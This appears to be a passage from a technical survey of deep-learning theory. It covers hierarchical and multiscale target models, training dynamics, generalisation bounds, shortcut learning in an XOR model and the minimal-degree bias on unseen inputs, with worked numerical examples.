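Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, although the correction changed their weights only slightly. The average correlation between a neuron's weights with and without the correction was 0.965, compared with 0.051 between the weights after the first stage and their random initial values.

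The theory predicts small corrections when the higher levels contribute little to the label. Image data seem to have this property. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight added less than one percentage point. Overfitting to higher levels could explain why freezing layers hurts performance, but a layer that trains alone to predict the label may also discard information that later layers could have used.

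Quadratic activations can also work well in practice. A 16-layer network with the activation z + 0.1z² reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.3% for the same architecture with ReLUs and 89.8% for the best kernel method in the comparison.

### The multiscale single-index model

In July 2026, Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, proved a result for training in which all the layers move from the start and at the same rate. The targets resemble convolutional networks whose patches do not overlap. With two levels, the input is a table of d patches with d numbers each. The first level applies the same single-index function to every patch, and the second applies another to the d results:

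zᵢ = φ(⟨u₁, patch i⟩)

y = φ(⟨u₂, z⟩)

Each level reduces every patch of d numbers to one number, so with K levels the whole input has d^K numbers. The learner has to find K hidden directions u₁, …, u_K, each with d entries. For K = 3 and d = 100, the input has a million numbers but only 300 weights are unknown.

If φ is the identity and K = 2, the average of the label times the input entry in row i and column j is the product of entry i of the hidden vector u₁ and entry j of the hidden vector u₂. For larger K, these averages form a K-dimensional table, or tensor, whose entries are products of K numbers, one from each hidden vector. The task therefore resembles tensor PCA, a well-studied problem in which a learner must find such a tensor hidden in noise. A nonlinear φ with average slope κ multiplies the tensor by κ^K and adds a distortion of total size about 1/√d.

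The student network has the same structure and activation as the target, with its own unit directions w₁, …, w_K. Training maximises the average product of the network's output and the label. While the overlaps are small, the signal in the gradient for w₁ is proportional to the product of the overlaps at the other K − 1 levels. Each overlap is about 1/√d at a random start, so this signal has size d^(−(K−1)/2). Finding the directions therefore takes about d^(K−1) samples, by the usual comparison of signal and noise.

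The distortion could be larger than the signal. For K = 3 and d = 100, the signal is about 0.01, while the distortion could contribute up to about 0.1. Bruna shows that the distortion consists mainly of a few simple tensors built from powers of the hidden weights, such as their squares. The student's directions overlap very little with these powers at the start, and the proof shows that the overlap stays small during training. The remaining distortion is about √d times smaller than the signal.

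For any fixed K ≥ 2, online SGD then raises every overlap to a constant within about d^(K−1) samples, or d(log d)² when K = 2. Another d^(K/2) log d samples bring the overlaps close to 1 for large d. The theorem assumes that

- φ is smooth and has a nonzero average slope, which means information exponent 1;
- the inputs are independent Gaussians;
- no entry of a hidden direction is much larger than the others, which is very likely for random directions;
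- the student starts with positive overlaps of at least order 1/√d and is not accidentally aligned with the distortion, which happens with a probability that does not shrink as d grows.

For K = 3 and d = 100, the SGD bound of d^(K−1) is 10,000 samples, far fewer than the million numbers in one input. So few samples can suffice because the network is built around the patches and shares its weights across them. A spectral method that rearranges the tensor into a matrix needs about d^⌈K/2⌉ samples, which is fewer than the SGD bound only when K is at least 4.

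Under further assumptions on φ, Bruna also proves that a two-layer network can approximate these targets to a small fixed squared error ε only if its width exceeds a power of d that grows as ε shrinks.

### Why the squared loss is harder

For a single neuron with weights of length 1 and Gaussian inputs, the average squared output is the same whichever direction the weights point. Minimising the average squared loss is therefore equivalent to maximising the correlation with the target. In the multiscale model, the average squared output varies slightly with the student's directions. This variation adds a term of about 1/√d to the gradient of the squared loss, and that term contains no information about the target. For K > 2, it can exceed the signal at the start of training.

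For K = 2, the two are of the same order. A companion paper by Dai and Bruna (2026), also titled *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, shows that training still succeeds because each overlap grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. Simultaneous online SGD on the squared loss needs about d(log d)² samples to raise both overlaps to a constant, and about d log(1/ε) more to bring them within ε of 1. The proof again assumes a favourable initialisation.

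Bruna compared the two losses in simulations, counting a run as successful if every overlap exceeded 0.75. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs with d = 64:

| Levels | Correlation loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

The settings differed between rows, so the numbers are best compared within a row. Dai and Bruna also tested φ(z) proportional to z² − 1, which has information exponent 2. SGD on the squared loss made no significant progress in this case, even with two levels and far more than d² samples.

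### Layers that train at different speeds

In *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) study the range between layerwise and simultaneous training. They train both layers of a network together, with the output layer learning R times faster than the hidden layer. The target is a single-index model with an unknown link function. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had predicted that, for large R, the network learns the Hermite components of the link function one after another, at times that depend on R.

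Gerbelot and Mourrat prove this prediction for the first two components. The network learns the constant component by a time of order (log R)/R, measured on the clock of the hidden layer. It learns the linear component by about

log R/(4σ₁g₁√R)

where σ₁ and g₁ are the linear Hermite coefficients of the activation and the link function.

The square root comes from the interaction between the layers. A neuron's overlap with the hidden direction grows at a rate proportional to its output weight, and its output weight grows at a rate proportional to R times its overlap, so both grow exponentially at a rate proportional to √R. The linear component is fit when the output weights reach about R^(1/4) and the overlaps about R^(−1/4). For R = 10,000, these sizes are about 10 and 0.1, and fitting the linear component takes about 0.023 units of time if both coefficients are 1.

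The quadratic component begins to matter at times of about R^(−1/4), or 0.1 in this example. Berthier and colleagues based their prediction for the higher components on equations that leave out the components already learned. Gerbelot and Mourrat show, in a simplified version of the dynamics, that leaving them out is not valid for the quadratic component. The constant and linear parts must stay correct while the network learns the quadratic part, and these constraints change how the neurons move. A small fraction of the neurons grow significantly, while the rest adjust to preserve what the network has already learned.

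The analysis follows gradient flow on the population loss for an infinitely wide network and infinitely many inputs, so it gives the order and timing of learning but no sample or width bounds. It also assumes that all Hermite coefficients of the activation and link function are positive. Without a linear component, a neuron that starts with zero overlap would never move towards the hidden direction.

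## What the bounds say about generalisation

Some of the theorems assume a fresh sample at every step, others assume a fixed training set, and a few analyse the population loss and give no sample bound. Those with sample bounds all guarantee low error on new inputs, but their proofs use different arguments, and the size of the bound depends largely on which argument is used.

### Fresh samples and reused samples

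In online SGD the current weights do not depend on the next sample, so the loss on that sample, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and the model is linear with 100 weights. Gradient descent on a fixed set of 100 samples can usually fit every label, so the training loss goes to zero. With fresh samples the expected squared loss never falls below 1, because no function of the input predicts a coin toss. Training and test error in online SGD are therefore equal in expectation, and the proof only has to show that the noise in individual gradients does not overwhelm their average.

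From the second pass over a fixed training set onward, the weights already depend on the samples being reused, so the proof must also rule out memorisation. The simplest way is to count the functions the network can compute. A yes-or-no function with an error rate of at least ε labels n independent samples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). If the network can compute at most H functions, the probability that any function among them with an error rate of at least ε fits all n samples is at most He^(−εn).

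A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each can compute at most 2^16,000 functions. With about 1.1 million samples, there is a 99% chance that every setting of the weights that fits the training set has an error below 1%. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the number of samples needed. Daniely's proof extends this argument to real-valued weights by rounding them to a fine grid. This requires the trained network to classify every training example with a margin, so that rounding cannot change the sign of an output.

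### Why width need not matter

Parameter counting gives no useful bound once the weights outnumber the samples. Norm-based bounds instead limit the size of the weights and depend on how well the model could fit random labels. Suppose a linear model has features of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most R, and each of n samples gets a random sign. The model's best average correlation with those signs is R/n times the length of the signed sum of the feature vectors. Because the signs mostly cancel, that sum has length at most about √n, so the correlation is at most about R/√n. This quantity, called the Rademacher complexity, bounds the gap between training and population loss up to a constant for many losses. About R²/ε² samples are therefore enough for a gap of ε, however many features there are.

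Similar bounds hold for deep ReLU networks, with the product of the layers' norms in place of R. Widening a network does not necessarily increase this product. For example, replacing one ReLU neuron with N copies, and dividing each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √N, changes neither the function the network computes nor the sum of squared weights in each layer.

Learned features help because they allow smaller output weights. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, and training has produced N hidden ReLUs that depend only on these two inputs, with weights of ±1 and all four sign patterns equally common. If the network's output is 1/√N times the weighted sum of the neurons, output weights of ±2/√N reproduce the target. The squares of these output weights sum to 4 for every d and N.

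Fixed random features need far more samples. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) shows that a random features model whose output weights have norm ‖a‖ can give a product of k inputs a coefficient of at most order ‖a‖/d^(k/2). For x₁x₂ with d = 1,000, the squared output weights must therefore sum to on the order of a million. Since the sample count grows with the square of the norm, this matches the dᵏ samples that kernel methods need.

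Finding the features also takes samples, about d for this target, up to logarithmic factors. That number depends on how strongly the gradient points towards the relevant inputs, and so mainly on the target. Extra neurons typically add only a logarithmic factor, which comes from needing accurate gradient estimates for all of them at once.

### Putting numbers into a bound

Daniely's bound on the probability of a wrong label relies on parameter counting, so it does grow with the size of the network. With the required width inserted, it is, up to logarithmic factors,

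D²(M + 1)⁴J^(2k+1) / (γ^(2k+4) n)

for a network with D layers and J labels. (A more general version covers images and sequences with labels at every position.) Take 100 labels, polynomials of degree k = 2 and coefficient norm M = 1. Let γ be 1/32, the most favourable value that its definition allows. Without D², the numerator divided by the power of γ is

16 · 100⁵ · 32⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²³

The bound on the probability is above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until n exceeds 1.8 × 10²³ × D². The theorem also requires about 2,300 layers for a hierarchy with a single level, which raises the threshold to about 9 × 10²⁹ samples. There are only 1.3 × 10³⁰ different inputs of 100 bits, so at this size the guarantee is hardly better than a lookup table. For labels that each depend on two others, the factor of 1.8 × 10²³ becomes 1.5 × 10³¹ with the constants Daniely proves.

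The task can be learned from far fewer samples than this. If each label depends on two inputs or simpler labels, there are about 315,000 possible rules per label. A learner can test them all, starting with the labels that depend only on inputs and then moving to those that depend on simpler labels. By the counting argument, about 130,000 samples are enough for this search to reach an error of 1% with 99% probability.

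The theorem shows that gradient descent on a general-purpose network can learn these targets without that search built in, using resources that grow only polynomially with the problem size. With 200 labels and 200 inputs, the threshold rises to about 3 × 10³¹ samples, while the number of possible inputs rises to 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The theorem therefore rules out an exponential barrier for this class of targets under every input distribution, but it can't be used to predict how much data a real network will need or which of two architectures will need less.

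### The best network of limited norm

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* avoids the dependence on width by using norms. It bounds the error of the network with the lowest training loss among all ReLU networks of a given depth whose layer norms multiply to at most R. A larger R lets the network approximate the target better but increases the sampling error, which is of order R/√n. The theorem sets R to balance the two and holds for any width above a threshold.

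The resulting rates are slow. For a balanced binary tree with L levels, built from two-input functions with bounded slope, the bound on the squared error falls as n^(−1/(6L+2)). With three levels and eight inputs, and ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 10²⁰ samples. Parameter-counting analyses of suitably small networks give a rate of n^(−1/2) for the same tree, so about 100 samples would guarantee the same error. The paper leaves open whether its rates can be improved.

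A more basic difference from Daniely's theorem is that this one assumes we already have the minimiser. It applies equally to trees that gradient descent can learn from final labels and to a tree whose parts each multiply two numbers, which computes a parity on ±1 inputs. It also does not show that ordinary training, without an explicit constraint, keeps the product of the norms small.

### Learning a shortcut first

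All these guarantees bound the average error over the distribution that produced the training samples, so a network can satisfy them and still fail on a rare kind of input.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that this happens in a simple case. The label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits. A third input, x₃, is not part of the target function but equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the samples. The remaining inputs are random. Ordinary online SGD with minibatches trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together on the logistic loss.

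Without the shortcut, this procedure learns XOR from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. With the shortcut, if λ is well below 1/log d, training for about as long gives a network that follows x₃. As d grows, its accuracy tends to 1 on inputs where x₃ equals the label and to 0 on the minority where it does not. If λ is 0.01, copying x₃ is right 99% of the time on the training distribution. A bound on overall error therefore guarantees some success on the minority inputs only if the bound is below λ.

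The shortcut dominates because x₃ correlates with the label by itself, while x₁ and x₂ do so only as a pair. Early in training, the weights for both features grow in proportion to their own size, but the growth for x₃ also includes a constant term. The corresponding term for XOR is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Later, the logistic loss makes the gap harder to close because it gives little weight to samples that the network already classifies confidently. The majority samples then contribute little to the gradient, and there are too few minority samples to make up for it.

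If λ stays constant as d grows, the network may recover. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, several neurons picked up XOR after about 500 steps when λ was large enough. Others kept the shortcut, so the network split into two groups of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron. Its shortcut weight settles where the output equals

ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is the log-odds that x₃ is right. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) times this number. The rate is 0.40 for λ = 0.1 and 0.014 for λ = 0.001, so XOR emerges nearly 30 times more slowly when exceptions are that rare.

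### Inputs missing from training

If λ were exactly zero, x₃ and −x₁x₂ would agree on every training sample, and no amount of data would distinguish them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues study this situation in general. Some inputs never appear in training, the learner sees all the others, and many functions fit the data perfectly. They find that several kinds of network tend towards the fit of lowest degree. More precisely, this is the fit with the least squared weight on its highest-degree terms, then on the next highest, and so on. In each of these examples it gives a wrong answer:

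| Target | Missing from training | Lowest-degree fit | Value at a missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −3 instead of 1 |
| Majority of x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) | 1 instead of −1 when x₃ = 1 |
| x₁x₂⋯x_k | Inputs with more than one −1 | x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1) | −19 instead of 1 when ten inputs are −1 |

For random features, this tendency arises because gradient descent from zero output weights finds the fit with the smallest norm, and, as described above, each additional degree multiplies the squared norm by about d. The proof covers sparse targets and suitable activations, and takes the width to infinity first, then d. Abbe and colleagues also prove the tendency for some linear networks with small initial weights when one input never varies.

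The rest of the evidence is experimental. With 15 inputs, a transformer with bidirectional attention learned almost exactly the lowest-degree fit. A network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network with mean-field scaling learned mixtures of that fit and the true target. A transformer that could attend only to earlier positions, with no explicit position information, sometimes departed from the pattern. Trained on x₁x₂ with x₁ always equal to 1, it learned 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂ on average. It behaved like this for two of the eight input placements that Abbe and colleagues tried.

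The parity in the last row of the table is a simple form of length generalisation, where a model trained on short problems has to solve longer ones. Here, the number of −1s corresponds to length. In a related result, *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if only the first few inputs vary during training, the lowest-degree fit ignores the others, so it cannot match a target that depends on them.

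Low degree is a less reliable guide to which function a model learns when inputs take more than two values. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) gives an example where the target is the constant 1, x₁ always equals 1 in training, and every other input takes at least three values. A random features model with activation (1 + z)² learns 0.4x₁ + 0.6 in the limit, although a constant would fit the training data just as well. If x₁ changes to −1, the model predicts 0.2 instead of 1.

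The preference for low degree can also be useful. Abbe and colleagues trained a network on the parity of 30 bits in stages, starting with samples that contained at most one −1 and raising the limit by one at each stage. Each stage adds terms of slightly higher degree, as in a staircase. The network learned the parity, but the same network trained without stages failed with up to 100,000 samples.

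### Measuring structure in natural data

The theorems can help explain ordinary deep learning only if natural data have the structure they assume. The leap is hard to define for natural data because its definition uses independent inputs, and neighbouring words or pixels are far from independent. Evidence for a usable hierarchy would have to show that intermediate features exist and that the final label, or some function of it, correlates with them strongly enough for a learner to detect.

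Most measurements of hierarchy in data concern whether it exists. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) describes quantitative measurements as scarce. Its experiments add noise to a text or image, then reconstruct it with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a little noise changes only isolated symbols. Near a critical noise level, a symbol high in the tree changes, and large blocks of the input below it change together. The blocks should therefore be largest at an intermediate noise level. The experiments found this peak in Wikipedia text and qualitatively similar behaviour in photographs.

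Training seems to follow the same order. According to *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025), language diffusion models trained on more text generate text with longer-range correlations, as one would expect if they learned small units before large ones.

Long-range correlations do not prove a hierarchy, however. In text, the correlation between two words falls as a power of the distance between them, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of an underlying tree. That inference assumes that correlations fall exponentially with distance in the tree, and that the trees are balanced, so that distance in the text grows exponentially with distance in the tree. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on parse trees of English and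 Japanese sentences, including about a million sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and found that neither held.

Sentences have a hierarchical grammar, but their trees branch mostly to one side. This matters for the sample bounds because the Random Hierarchy Model's sample count, m^L, is a power of the input length only when the tree is balanced. Sentences also differ statistically from the class of context-free grammars that includes the model. The trees of whole texts, with their paragraphs and sections, might fit the assumptions better, but annotated collections are too small to check.

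Other studies look for sparse or staircase-like structure in trained models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask some of the words or image patches in an input and write the model's output as a weighted sum of products of the masking choices, like the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function. About 200 coefficients described the output well on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) similarly finds that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs on masked inputs.

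To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues take each large term, remove one input at a time, and calculate what share of the resulting smaller terms are also large. The average was above 80% in both tasks, based on 20 examples from each. A constant plus the four-term staircase scores only 62%, because most of the smaller terms are absent. But terms with a single input score 100% whenever the constant is large, so a high average may partly reflect how many of the large terms have only one input.

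These measurements also describe the function a network has learned, not the data. Gradient descent finds staircase-like terms most easily, so a trained network could look staircase-like even if the data also contained parity-like structure that the network had not learned. A more direct test would use data with annotated intermediate features, such as parse trees or object parts, and measure how strongly each feature correlates with the final label.
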